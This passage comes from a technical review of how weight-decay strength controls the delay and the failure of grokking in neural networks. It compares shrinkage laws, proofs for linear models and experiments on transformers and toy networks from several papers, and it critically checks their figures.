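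delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ).

The factor of 2 is there only because V is a squared norm. Written with plain norms, the same delay is ln(‖θ_mem‖/‖θ_post‖)/(ηλ).

In this formula, the delay depends much more on the strength of decay than on the size of the weights. Doubling λ halves the delay if the two norms stay the same, whereas doubling V_mem only adds ln 2/(2ηλ) steps, which is 347 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

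The formula's weak point is that it assumes the gradient contributes nothing. With cross-entropy, the gradient still pushes the weights to grow after memorisation, which partly offsets the decay. Real weights should therefore shrink somewhat more slowly than the formula predicts.

Truong and colleagues derive a similar law from an inequality. They argue that the expected squared norm falls by at least the fraction ηλ per step, apart from a small term for gradient noise. Their result depends on η, λ and the two norms in the same way, but does not determine the constant factor.

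### A sweep over decay strengths

The paper also measures how the delay changes with λ for addition modulo 97, using η = 0.001 and ten seeds for each strength. All the seeds generalised at the four strengths in the table below. The paper gives the delay only after multiplying it by λ and dividing it by ln(V_mem/V_post). The observed delays given here were calculated by reversing that adjustment using the averages, so they are approximate.

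| λ | V_mem | V_post | Delay from the law | Observed delay | Total time to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 | 990 | 2,100 |

This is a good match for a formula with no adjustable constant. But the errors follow a pattern, with the observed delay longer than the law predicts under weak decay and shorter under strong decay. At λ = 1 the adjusted delay varied by about a third between seeds, so the shortfall there could be chance. At λ = 0.1 it varied by only 6 per cent, too little to explain the 25 per cent excess. Across the whole range, the observed delay fell about twelvefold, while the law predicts an 8.4-fold fall.

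The total time to generalise fell only sixfold, not tenfold as Truong and colleagues expected. They attribute the difference to stronger decay compressing the ratio of the norms, but the logarithm of that ratio rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2.3. A simpler explanation is that the total includes the time to memorise, which grew from roughly 600 to 1,100 steps as decay became stronger. As a result, the total time over this range is roughly proportional to λ^−0.8, while the delay is roughly proportional to λ^−1.1.

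With λ = 0.01 or 0.001, no seed generalised within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that decay this weak leaves no difference in norm to drive the change. The law suggests that the runs were simply too short. If the ratio of the norms were the same as at λ = 0.1, the delay would be about 97,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and nearly a million at λ = 0.001. In 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01, shrinkage alone would remove about a quarter of the squared norm. The recorded value fell by 19 per cent, from 14,686 to 11,877, so the weights were shrinking at close to the expected speed and still had a long way to go. Anyone who keeps PyTorch's default strength at this learning rate could therefore easily stop training too early to see grokking. (At λ = 2 and above, training fails for a different reason, which the next section covers.)

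### How fast the weights shrink

Truong and colleagues fitted an exponential curve with a floor, V_t = Aρᵗ + C, to the squared norm between memorisation and generalisation. At λ = 1, the fitted rate, 1 − ρ, averaged 0.0014 per step. This is 40 per cent higher than ηλ = 0.001, and they attribute the difference to AdamW, arguing that its rescaled gradient steps can only make the norm shrink faster.

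The comparison doesn't account for the norm being squared. If the weights shrink by a fraction of 0.001 per step, their squared norm shrinks by 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002. The fitted rate is therefore slower than pure shrinkage, so there is no need to assume that AdamW amplifies the decay. A slower rate would be expected if the training gradient still opposed the decay.

The predicted delays in the same paper support this reading. For one set of runs with modulus 97, the average squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307, and the paper lists a predicted delay of 1,322 steps. A rate of 0.002 gives 1,319 steps, while the fitted rate, which the paper says it used, would give about 1,800.

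### A consistency check, not a forecast

V_post is measured after the network has generalised, so the sweep can't count as a forecast. The comparison is also partly circular, because if the squared norm shrinks at a steady rate of about 2ηλ, then ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) is roughly the time between the two measurements, whatever made the network generalise. The match shows that weight decay controls the norm during the delay, but not that the network generalises because its norm has reached a particular value.

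The sweep is evidence against a single target norm. At λ = 0.1, the networks had a general solution with a squared norm of 1,942. At λ = 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm from 2,648 to 1,942 about 155 steps after memorisation, but the networks generalised more than 800 steps later. If there is a critical norm for generalisation, as Liu and colleagues proposed, it must depend on how the network reached it.

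A real forecast requires estimating V_post in advance. Truong and colleagues propose fitting the curve to the first 100 steps after memorisation and using its floor C as the estimate. Over 60 seeds, their predicted delays were wrong by 34.6 per cent on average, and 57 of the 60 were too long. All the seeds used the same task and settings, and their delays had a standard deviation of only about 19 per cent of the mean, so guessing the mean delay every time would have been more accurate. A more useful test would be to predict the delay at a decay strength not used to set up the method.

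### Different tasks at the same strength

The logarithm in the law has weaker support than the factor 1/λ. Truong and colleagues tested it by keeping λ = 1 and using seven moduli from 53 to 127, with seven seeds each. Networks trained with larger moduli had smaller norm ratios and shorter delays, and the correlation across all 49 runs was 0.91. But the average delay fell by a factor of 3.6, from 2,086 to 585 steps, while the law predicts a factor of 1.7.

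More than half of that fall in the delay came from slower memorisation. Half of the addition table went into the training set, so a larger modulus gave the networks more pairs to memorise. Memorisation time rose from 250 to 1,086 steps, while the total time to generalise fell only from 2,336 to 1,671. A shorter delay may therefore reflect slower memorisation.

The law underestimates the delay for multiplication. With modulus 97, the delay was 3,320 steps, about three and a half times as long as for addition. The law attributes the longer delay to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about a fifth larger. The law gives about 1,600 steps, less than half the measured delay. Something other than the distance the weights have to shrink must be slowing generalisation, perhaps slow growth of the general circuit.

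One of the tasks showed no delay. A small network was trained to classify strings of 20 to 40 bits by whether an odd number of three particular bits were on. In all 15 runs, it learned to classify the training and test examples at about the same time, and its squared norm then rose by 64 to 97 per cent on average. This is consistent with the shrinkage law, since there was no larger memorising solution to shrink, but also with almost any other theory in which delayed generalisation requires the network to memorise first.

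### A proof for ridge regression

In linear regression, the shrinkage argument can be made exact. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a linear model can fit its training data early, stay wrong on unseen data for an arbitrarily long time, and then generalise. They studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². The model predicts

f(x) = θ · φ(x),

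where φ(x) is a fixed list of m features. It has n training examples, with m larger than n, and the correct answers follow a linear rule in the same features, without noise. The weights start at random values with variance ν².

Because there are more features than examples, part of the weight vector has no effect on any training prediction. Call this part θ⊥. It is at right angles to the feature vectors of all the training examples, so the gradient of the training error never changes it. Only weight decay does:

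θ⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ⊥(0).

Unseen inputs usually overlap with θ⊥, so its random starting values add errors to the model's predictions on them. The rest of the weights fit the training examples at a speed that depends mainly on the data. The model therefore fits the training examples early but can't generalise until weight decay has removed enough of θ⊥.

Xu and colleagues give explicit bounds for features drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/m, when the true rule has norm 1. If ηλ is at most 0.01, the error on unseen data stays above a small target ε until at least step

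t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν²/(8mε)] / (2.02ηλ).

This bound is again a logarithm divided by about 2ηλ, but the logarithm now compares the error from the random starting weights with the target error. In their standard experiment (n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01), the bound is about 12,000 steps, and halving λ doubles it. Their upper limit on the time to fit the training data doesn't contain λ, and is about 1,500 steps under a standard estimate of how varied random features are. The measured times followed the predicted scaling, including a logarithmic increase with the initial variance ν². When the researchers trained both layers of a small neural network to output zero, the times responded to the settings in a similar way.

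Weight decay is essential in this model because without it θ⊥ would never change from its starting values. Decay speeds up generalisation here because the model only has to lose harmful random weights, whereas in Gning and Dohmatob's faint-signal model it held back useful weights that had to grow. A network that has to both lose harmful weights and grow useful ones may not follow a simple 1/λ law.

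The proof also requires weak decay and noise-free answers. Xu and colleagues couldn't extend it to data that the model can't fit perfectly. With their methods, very weak decay in that setting might prevent generalisation altogether.

Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved that, under weight decay, training changes sharply from lazy to rich in neural networks whose output scales as a power of the weights. But their proof shows only that training approaches a point satisfying certain necessary conditions for an optimum. Such a point may not be the best solution, so Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't by itself establish grokking. The theorem does suggest that a delayed change under weak decay isn't limited to linear models.

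### Momentum and the decay clock

Momentum can make the same decay act much faster. In Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, the optimiser is the heavy-ball method, which keeps a velocity v for each weight and carries a fraction β of it into the next step:

v ← βv − η(∇L + λθ)

θ ← θ + v.

Consider again a direction in which the weights don't affect the training predictions. The loss gradient is zero there, so decay alone drives the velocity. If the velocity is changing slowly, v ≈ βv − ηλθ, and therefore

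v ≈ −ηλθ/(1 − β).

The weights shrink by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, so their decay time is about (1 − β)/(ηλ). With β = 0.9, they shrink ten times as fast as they would without momentum. This approximation holds when ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)², and only for coupled decay, where the decay term passes through the velocity. With decoupled decay, the decay time stays at 1/(ηλ).

Kim divides the directions in weight space that don't affect the training predictions into those that change predictions on unseen inputs and those that change no predictions at all. In a linear test model with 60 weights and eight training examples, eight directions affect the training predictions, 12 affect only the predictions on unseen inputs, and 40 affect no output. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the other 52 directions at the same slow rate, but only the group of 12 can delay generalisation.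 The total parameter norm combines all 60 directions, which helps explain why it can be a poor guide to the delay.

If the part of the weights in those 12 directions has size q₀, the time it takes to fall to a small size ε is approximately

(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(q₀/ε).

An exact version of this formula matched the simulated times to within 2.2 per cent for 36 combinations of η, λ and β.

### Changing the leftover weights directly

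A sweep over λ changes the whole course of training, so it can't isolate the shrinkage of the leftover weights. Kim's linear model allows a cleaner test. At step 3,000, long after the model had fitted its training data, Kim multiplied both the part of the weights in the 12 relevant directions and its velocity by a factor between 0.03 and 30. This changed the training predictions by no more than rounding error. Training then continued as before.

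When this part was made ten times larger, it fell below a fixed threshold about 1,100 steps later, and when it was made smaller, it did so sooner. The shift was proportional to the logarithm of the scaling factor and matched the theory to eight significant figures. In this model, then, larger leftover weights cause a longer wait. But the result follows from the algebra of a linear model, and Kim treats the simulation as a check on the theory and the code. It doesn't show that the same change would work in a deep network, and Kim leaves that question open.

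The closest comparison in a transformer is the fixed-norm experiment of Liu and colleagues. It held the norm of all the weights fixed from the start of training, so it doesn't show which part of the weights mattered.

Kim tested the timing formula on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 pairs, starting with weights five times the usual size. In the main run, training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90 per cent after about 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90 per cent in time, the number of steps was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01, very close to the predicted power of 1. But all the runs used the same seed and training set, and λ varied by only a factor of three.

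Other measurements from the main run agree less closely with the theory. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, while the theory predicted 0.0006. Kim identified the relevant directions at step 2,000, and the part of the weights along them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. The relevant directions apparently changed as the network learned new features. The linear theory still gave about the right timescale, even though its assumption of fixed directions no longer held.

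### A weaker effect in transformers with normalisation

The strongest evidence against a general 1/λ law comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* The researchers used AdamW to train two-layer transformers on half of the table for division modulo 113. They tested 16 network widths and five decay strengths from 0.01 to 1, with five seeds per combination, for a total of 400 runs. They then fitted a power law to the average time for the 12 widths at which every run generalised.

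In the median result, the time to generalise was proportional to λ^−0.51, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.56 to −0.47 for the exponent. Ten times the decay made the networks generalise about 3.3 times as fast, and a hundred times the decay about 11 times as fast. Under a 1/λ law, the figures would be 10 and 100. The researchers conclude that the time to minimise the norm can't fully explain the delay.

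They measured the number of epochs from the start of training to 99 per cent test accuracy. This includes memorisation, so it is longer than the delay. In one run with λ = 1, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training examples at epoch 55 and on the test examples at epoch 95, so memorisation took more than half of the total. If the total rose by a factor of 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and memorisation still took 55 epochs, the delay would rise from 40 epochs to about 250, or more than sixfold. The exponent for the delay would then be about −0.8, which is closer to the shrinkage law's exponent but still smaller in magnitude.

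This is only an illustration, because memorisation time may also depend on λ, but it shows why the figure of −0.51 isn't directly comparable with a law for the delay. The matching figure from Truong and colleagues' sweep, also counted from the start of training, is about −0.8. The two experiments' results therefore still differ when measured the same way, though the experiments also differ in task, depth and range of λ.

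### Toy networks with and without normalisation

Normalisation layers could explain part of the difference. The transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* use RMS normalisation, which divides a list of internal signals by its root-mean-square size. Halving all the weights that feed such a layer also halves the signals, and the division cancels the change. Shrinking these weights by the same factor therefore has almost no effect on the network's answers, whether it has memorised or generalised.

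To examine this, the researchers trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 quadratic units, on subtraction modulo 97. They compared a version without normalisation, one that normalises only the hidden layer, and one that also normalises the output weights. The last has a separate output scale that weight decay doesn't apply to. The table gives the power of λ that best fits each version's times.

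| Toy network | Total time to generalise | Delay after memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | −0.94 | −1.04 |
| Hidden layer only | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| Hidden layer and output weights | −0.45 | −0.46 |

The delay closely follows the 1/λ law without normalisation, but is roughly proportional to 1/√λ with full normalisation. In the fully normalised case, measuring total time instead of delay gives nearly the same scaling, so memorisation time is less likely to fully explain the weaker effect in the transformers. The evidence is thin because the fully normalised version had only two seeds and the others three.

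Not every network without normalisation followed the 1/λ law either. In a separate comparison, the researchers switched from AdamW to full-batch gradient descent after 100 epochs. The exponent was −0.94 for the time to 50 per cent test accuracy but −0.54 for the time to 99 per cent, so the later part of the rise in accuracy evidently depended on weight decay differently from the earlier part.

Each normalisation layer in the transformer multiplies its signals by trainable factors, called gains, which weight decay also shrinks. The researchers also compared two otherwise identical networks, one with these gains frozen and one with them trained. The exponents were −0.61 and −0.66, so training the gains changed the exponent little. Both networks still normalised their signals, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a transformer without normalisation.

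### A possible source of the square root

Weight decay can still affect a normalised network by changing how far each update turns the weights. Scaling the weights doesn't change the network's outputs, which depend only on the weights' direction. An update of a given length turns a small weight vector through a larger angle than a large one, so decay makes each update change the direction more by keeping the weights small.

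A short calculation gives the size of the effect. When only direction matters, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so an update of length s adds about s² to the squared norm V. Decay removes about 2ηλV. The two balance when

V = s²/(2ηλ),

and the angle turned in each step is then approximately

s/√V = √(2ηλ).

Adam's momentum multiplies this angle by √[(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)]. With η = 0.001 and β₁ = 0.9, the weights turn by about 0.6 degrees per step at λ = 1 and 0.2 degrees at λ = 0.1. If the weights have to turn through a fixed angle to reach the general solution, and every step turns them in the right direction, the time is proportional to 1/√(ηλ). The resulting exponent of −0.5 is close to the measured −0.51.

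The researchers offer this only as a candidate explanation, because it depends on steady progress in one direction. If each step turned the weights in a random direction, the typical angle covered would grow only as the square root of the number of steps. The time would then be proportional to 1/(ηλ), the same as under the shrinkage law. They haven't measured whether the weights in their transformers turn steadily or randomly during the wait, or whether the relevant weights have reached the balance that the calculation assumes.

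Three further runs, one each at λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1, suggest that decay has less influence on the start of the process. At all three strengths, the numerical patterns that the finished network relied on most reached one and a half times an even share of the total after about 20 to 30 epochs. The tenfold change in λ had no obvious effect on when the network began to favour these patterns, although small differences would be impossible to detect with a single seed for each strength.

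## Why too much weight decay prevents generalisation

Stronger weight decay shortens the delay only up to a point. Past it, networks fail to generalise, and most can't even fit their training examples. A network needs weights of a certain size to produce confident outputs, and very strong decay shrinks the weights faster than training can grow them. The useful range can end abruptly. In two of the experiments below, every run failed at a decay strength only two or three times the one that gave the shortest delay.

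### The smallest weights that can fit the data

In a linear model, the minimum size follows from one inequality. Suppose that the model's outputs are Aθ, where A is a fixed matrix of features, and that the correct outputs form a vector y. The matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a fixed factor, written ‖A‖, so any weights that produce y must satisfy

‖θ‖ ≥ ‖y‖/‖A‖.

Truong and colleagues apply this to modular addition by treating the network as roughly linear once it fits the data. They argue that the general solution needs a squared norm of at least an amount that grows with the number of frequencies it uses, while a memorising solution typically needs one that grows with the modulus. If so, lowering the available norm rules out memorising solutions first. The network can then fit the data only by generalising, until the norm falls below the general solution's minimum and it can't fit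 the data at all. Liu and colleagues saw both effects in their fixed-norm experiments.

This argument applies to loss, however, not accuracy. Scaling all the weights down together lowers a network's confidence but needn't change its answers, so a minimum norm alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls to chance.

Small weights also weaken the gradient. In a network with L layers, no bias terms and logits close to zero, scaling the weights by c scales the gradient by about c^(L−1) but the decay term only by c, so the ratio of gradient to decay scales by about c^(L−2). In a three-layer network, halving the weights roughly halves this ratio. Under plain gradient descent, weights that fall below a certain size therefore keep shrinking, however clear the pattern in the data.

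### An exact threshold in a deep linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study a network simple enough to show the exact point at which weight decay prevents generalisation. The network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. It learns separate features, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. Each feature has a strength a in the data and a strength s in the network, and training should move s towards a.

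Suppose that the L layers share a feature equally. Each then contributes a weight of s^(1/L), and the squares of these weights add up to L·s^(2/L). With a penalty of β/2 times the sum of squared weights, which is coupled decay of strength β, the total loss for the feature is

½(s − a)² + (Lβ/2)s^(2/L).

(The main formula in the paper omits the factor L from the penalty, so the figures here come from a fresh calculation with the factor included.) Setting the slope to zero gives

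s − a + βs^(2/L−1) = 0.

For three layers this becomes β = (a − s)s^(1/3). The right-hand side is zero at s = 0, rises to a peak at s = a/4, and returns to zero at s = a. The height of the peak is the largest penalty at which the network can hold on to the feature:

β_c = 3(a/4)^(4/3).

The weight decay threshold above which a feature is lost is about 0.35 for a feature of strength 0.8 and 0.41 for one of strength 0.9, so increasing the decay removes weaker features first. Each feature disappears suddenly, dropping from a quarter of its full strength at the threshold to zero just above it.

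| Penalty β | Learned strength (a = 0.8) | Learned strength (a = 0.9) | Smallest start that grows (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.069 |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.37 | none |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last column comes from the smaller of the two solutions of the same equation. A feature that starts below this threshold shrinks to zero, and one that starts above it grows to the learned strength. With weak decay, almost any starting strength is enough. With β = 0.30, the feature has to start at nearly a tenth of its strength in the data, so a network that starts with small weights can fail to learn it even when decay is well below the level at which the learned state disappears.

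The learned state can survive even when a strength of zero has a lower total loss. For a = 0.8, this happens when β is between (a/2)^(4/3), or about 0.295, and 0.351. In this range, a trained network keeps the feature only because it has already learned it, unless noise from small batches makes it lose the feature.

Ersoy and Wiesner checked the thresholds on a three-layer network with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They trained it fully without a penalty, then changed β in steps of 0.01 and retrained at each step. The test error jumped at 0.36 and again at 0.42, the first steps above the calculated thresholds of 0.351 and 0.411.

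Deeper networks lose features at lower weight decay. With weight decay β, a one-layer network learns a feature of strength a at strength a/(1 + β), which never reaches zero. A two-layer network learns it at strength a − β, so a feature of strength 0.8 shrinks smoothly to zero at β = 0.8. For the same feature, the limit drops to β = 0.35 with three layers and 0.28 with four.

Manir and Rupa found something similar in nonlinear networks. They trained networks of different depths on addition modulo 97, using SGD with λ = 0.002 and η = 0.01. Four of five two-layer networks generalised. None of the five four-layer networks did, or even reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training examples. Three of five eight-layer networks generalised, but they had residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, so their outputs were no longer a pure product of all the layers. They were also twice as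 wide and had normalisation layers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

If the feature that carries the rule is the weakest, weight decay can remove it first while the network goes on fitting its training labels with other features. This happened in Gning and Dohmatob's model, where the useful signal was weak and a modest amount of decay pushed its coefficient to zero.

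### How AdamW limits each weight

AdamW's updates stay at about η per step even when small weights produce small gradients. AdamW networks can therefore learn under weight decay that would shrink the same network's weights to near zero under SGD (see the section after next). The size of the updates still limits how much decay they can tolerate.

Suppose first that the gradient part of an update never moves a weight by more than η. After one step with decoupled decay,

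|θ_new| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|θ| + η.

If |θ| is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is also at most 1/λ, so the weight stays in that range. If |θ| starts above 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least the fraction ηλ per step. This is because each step's decay removes ηλ|θ| while the gradient can add at most η, and the two are equal at |θ| = 1/λ. At λ = 1 every weight ends up between −1 and 1, and at λ = 5 between −0.2 and 0.2.

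In practice, Adam updates can exceed η. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a weight that receives one large gradient after a long quiet period moves by about 3.2η. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, avoid this problem by bounding the average update instead of each one. They show that the limit of 1/λ holds at any batch size if β₁ = β₂, and holds approximately if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂.

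They also prove where full-batch AdamW ends up if it converges, provided that β₁ is no larger than β₂ and the learning rate never rises and doesn't fall too quickly. At the end point, no weight is larger than 1/λ in magnitude, and no small change within that limit would lower the training loss to first order. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), this point is the true minimum within the limit. So if no weights within the limit fit the data, AdamW can't converge to a fit.

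To test the limit, Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with η ≈ 0.0032 and λ = 1 or 2. The largest weight settled at or below 1/λ when β₁ and β₂ were equal, and also when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. It stayed above 1/λ with the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, where ηλ was at least 0.0032, more than three times 1 − β₂. Many grokking experiments are near the boundary where ηλ equals 1 − β₂, since η = 0.001 and λ = 1 make both equal to 0.001 at the default β₂.

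AdamW's limit of 1/λ on the size of a weight is too loose to explain collapse in most transformers. A weight reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps pushing in the same direction, and most gradients don't. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square weight when a transformer generalised. It was 0.025 at λ = 1, where the limit is 1, and 0.016 at λ = 5, where the limit is 0.2. Typical weights were therefore at least twelve times below the limit.

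The limit on weight size may matter more in a network that needs large weights. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on addition modulo 97. The network divides its outputs by 128, so its weights have to be large. In the version trained with squared error, the first-layer weights had a root-mean-square size of about 4.6 after generalisation. In the version trained with cross-entropy at η = 0.01, all five seeds generalised at λ = 0.1, where the limit is 10, but none did at λ = 0.3, where the limit is 3.3. The typical weight size of 4.6 in the squared-error version is below the first limit but above the second.

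That match is suggestive at best. The weight sizes come from a different loss function, and ηλ = 0.003 at the weight decay strength where runs failed, so the limit may not have held exactly. The match also doesn't explain why the weights in the failed runs went nearly to zero instead of stopping near 3.3.

The small constant ε in the denominator of Adam's update may account for the rest. Once √v̂ falls below ε, AdamW acts like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, and small weights lose their protection. Mehendale and Chopra found at least 87 per cent of weights in this state late in training. They measured this in networks that had generalised, so ε's role in collapse remains a guess.

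### Whether the limit follows λ or ηλ

Whether a network learns or collapses depends on the weight decay coefficient λ rather than on ηλ, the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights at each step. The learning rate η multiplies both the gradient term and the decay term of an update, so halving η makes the weights follow nearly the same path in twice as many steps. The point at which the two terms balance therefore depends on λ, while the time needed to reach it depends on ηλ. This holds for both SGD and AdamW, as long as η is small enough for the steps to approximate a smooth path.

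Manir and Rupa's results with four-layer networks are consistent with this. Their networks generalised at η = 0.03 and λ = 0.001, where ηλ was 0.00003, but failed to fit at η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002, where ηλ was only 0.00002. If ηλ set the limit, the networks with the lower ηλ should have been less likely to fail. However, the networks that failed were also half as wide, so a clean test would change only η.

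The product ηλ should matter more when η isn't small in this sense. For example, the AdamW limit of 1/λ can fail when ηλ is too large compared with 1 − β₂. The product should also matter more in networks with normalisation layers. Shrinking the weights before these layers doesn't drive the network's output to zero, but it increases the angle through which those weights turn at each step, which is proportional to √(ηλ). If a network fails because its weights keep turning too far to settle, the point at which this happens should depend on ηλ. No experiment covered here distinguishes this kind of failure from one caused by ordinary shrinkage.

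### Networks that never fit

Mehendale and Chopra's cross-entropy runs show the clearest collapses. They trained five seeds at each decay strength for 100,000 steps. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the average time to generalise from 10,100 to 2,300 steps. At λ = 0.3 and λ = 1, all the weights decayed to near zero and test accuracy stayed at chance. The first layer's effective rank was 1, meaning its weights used a single direction, compared with about 116 out of a possible 128 at λ = 0.1.

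Manir and Rupa found an even smaller gap between helpful and excessive weight decay when they varied λ for the four-layer network at η = 0.03. With three seeds per value, the average delay fell from 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 to 25,333 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.002, none of the runs reached 99 per cent training accuracy within 60,000 steps, although these networks normally reached it in about 2,000.

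A rough calculation suggests that a good solution still existed at λ = 0.002 but training failed to reach it. In a run at λ = 0.001, the root-mean-square weight at generalisation was 0.0225. For a network with about 1.15 million weights, that gives a squared norm of about 580, and hence a penalty of 0.58 at λ = 0.002. A network with zero weights gives every answer equal probability and has a loss of ln 97, or 4.57. Unless the training loss of the general solution was close to 4, its total loss, including the penalty, would have been much lower than that. Similarly, in the deep linear network, a feature that starts too small disappears even though a better state is available.

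Too much weight decay also stops very small transformers from generalising. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, using 80 of the 100 pairs and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.003. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on the other 20 pairs reached 70 per cent. The success rate was 20 per cent without weight decay, 27 per cent at λ = 0.01, 90 per cent at λ = 0.1 and zero at λ = 1.

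Ootani gives ten seeds for each strength, which can't produce a rate of 27 per cent. The figure matches a later experiment at the same strength, in which 81 of 300 seeds succeeded. Either way, the difference between 20 and 27 per cent could easily be due to chance in groups of ten, unlike the drop from 90 per cent to zero. The failed runs at λ = 1 had an average best accuracy of only 2 per cent. The network can output any of 512 symbols, and giving the same digit every time would score about 10 per cent, so these networks had probably stopped answering with digits.

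Ootani also showed that a single run is weak evidence near the edge of the useful range. At λ = 0.01, changing the number of processor threads reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, even though this only alters the order in which the computer adds numbers. The overall success rate changed little (74 versus 81 successes).

Larger transformers tolerated more weight decay in absolute terms. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained four-layer transformers with 0.82 million parameters on addition modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001. Roughly 90 to 100 per cent of runs generalised with weight decay λ between 0.1 and 2, and the time to generalise fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 across that range. At λ = 10 the networks collapsed, and all their attention heads, the parts that determine which input symbols to combine, had identical patterns. This would be expected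 if the weights controlling attention had shrunk to nothing, because every head would then attend to all the symbols equally.

Making the network larger didn't prevent the collapse. Verma also trained models with 19 million and 85 million parameters, using ten seeds for each combination of size and decay strength. At λ = 1, where the smallest model generalised reliably, the largest had collapsed into the same state of identical heads by epoch 3,000. The largest model had 12 layers instead of four, and the deep linear network suggests that this extra depth would make it more fragile. But Verma used the same learning rate for every size, and a rate that suits a small transformer can be too high for a large one. Verma also tested only three decay strengths (0.01, 0.1 and 1), too few to determine how the limit changes with size.

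| Network | Optimiser and η | Strongest decay that worked | Decay at which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, no attention (Manir and Rupa) | SGD, 0.03 | 0.001 (3 of 3 runs) | 0.002 (0 of 3) |
| One hidden layer (Mehendale and Chopra) | AdamW, 0.01 | 0.1 (5 of 5) | 0.3 (0 of 5) |
| 11,856-parameter transformer (Ootani) | AdamW, 0.003 | 0.1 (90%) | 1 (0%) |
| One-layer transformer, width 128 (Truong and colleagues) | AdamW, 0.001 | 1 (10 of 10) | 2 (3 of 10), 5 (0 of 10) |
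| Four-layer transformer, width 128 (Verma) | AdamW, 0.001 | 2 (about 90% or more) | 10 (collapse) |
| One-layer transformer, width 512 (Manir and Rupa) | AdamW, 0.001 | 5 (3 of 3) | not reached |

The limit on λ or ηλ varies between networks. Among the AdamW networks, one failed at λ = 0.3 and another succeeded at λ = 5. Ootani's network failed at ηλ = 0.003, while Manir and Rupa's transformer succeeded at 0.005. Across the experiments, the fastest reliable setting tends to be close to the limit, because the delay keeps falling as λ or ηλ rises, until learning breaks down.

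Manir and Rupa describe the useful range of weight decay as narrow, but their results support this only for the network without attention. Their transformer generalised in every run from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, the strongest they tried. They call λ = 5 its optimum because it gave the shortest average delay over three seeds. With five seeds, the average delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5, so the claimed optimum is probably due to chance.

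### Networks that fit but don't generalise in time

With too little decay, by contrast, the network fits its training examples but does not improve on unseen ones before the experiment ends. This happened in all three seeds for Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks at λ = 0.00001 and for their transformers at λ = 0.01. It also happened in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, with three seeds at each value.

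Those last runs, at 25,000 steps, were probably too short. At λ = 1 the same transformer took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to generalise. If the time is inversely proportional to λ, generalisation should take roughly 22,000 to 70,000 steps at λ = 0.3 and 65,000 to 210,000 at λ = 0.1.

The lower end of the useful range therefore depends on how long the networks are trained. Verma puts it at λ = 0.0158 for the smallest transformer, the strength at which half of the runs would generalise, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.011 to 0.020. A longer experiment could easily give a lower figure. The upper end does not depend on training time in the same way, because a network whose weights have decayed to zero cannot recover with more training.

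Runs close to the upper limit can be hard to classify. At λ = 2, only three of Truong and colleagues' ten seeds generalised, after 43,667 steps on average, compared with 2,100 at λ = 1. They attribute this to the lack of a larger memorising solution for weight decay to shrink. The average squared norm was 599 when the networks fitted the training data and 602 after they generalised.

That can't be the whole explanation, because with no difference between the two norms there should be no delay, yet these networks took about twenty times longer to generalise. Their weights weren't too small to hold a general solution either, since networks at λ = 1 had an average squared norm of only 266 after generalising. The networks at λ = 2 may have struggled to fit the training data at all, then generalised almost as soon as they managed it, which would explain why the two norms were nearly equal. The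 published averages can't confirm this because they don't include the time of memorisation at λ = 2.

At λ = 5, no seed generalised. The results include no norm at memorisation, which suggests that no run memorised the training data either. The final squared norm was 232, only 13 per cent below that of the general solutions at λ = 1, so a low total norm alone is a weak sign of collapse, and training accuracy is a better one.

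### Losing generalisation late in training

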